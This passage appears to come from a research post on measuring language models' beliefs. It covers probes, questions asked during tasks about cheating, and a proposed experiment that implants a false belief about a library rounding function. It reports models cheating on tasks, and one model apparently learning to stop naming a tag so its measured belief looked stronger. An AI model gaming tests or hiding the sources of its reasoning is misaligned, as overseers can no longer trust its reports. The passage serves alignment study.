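Asking a model directly shows what it will assert as the Assistant in a conversation, but that may be a poor guide to what it will assume 40 steps into a coding task. When that assumption matters, it is better to ask during the task. One commenter on the post reports, anecdotally, that models often answer honestly when asked, while cheating, whether they are doing what they should. It also helps to challenge the model's answer and to set a task that depends on it, as Slocum and colleagues did.

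Probes have the same limitation. A probe may find that a model marks "this is a simulation" as false while answering questions, but this doesn't show how the model marks it during a hack. Training can also move the truth direction. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, deeper character training made the model treat some modern truths as less true, but only a probe retrained on the new model detected this.

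Developers also have to avoid training on the measurement. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for acting on a claim without naming the tag as its source, and its measured belief rose on several tests. They warn that these tests are now harder to trust, because the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more firmly.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes the goal of thought logging, which means building a system that uses an AI's internal workings to list its beliefs and other attitudes over time. If split personas exist, the log would also need to record the context in which each belief guides the model.

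Researchers could test the split directly by implanting a false belief and then rewarding a model for results that contradict it. They would first train the model on documents claiming that a common library function rounds down when it rounds up. They would then reward it for passing tests that programs relying on the claim would fail. If outcome feedback corrects a single shared belief, the model should also stop repeating the claim to users and change its estimates that depend on the function. If feedback creates a separate belief for rewarded work, the model's programs would become correct while its explanations stayed wrong. A second copy trained with random rewards would be the control.
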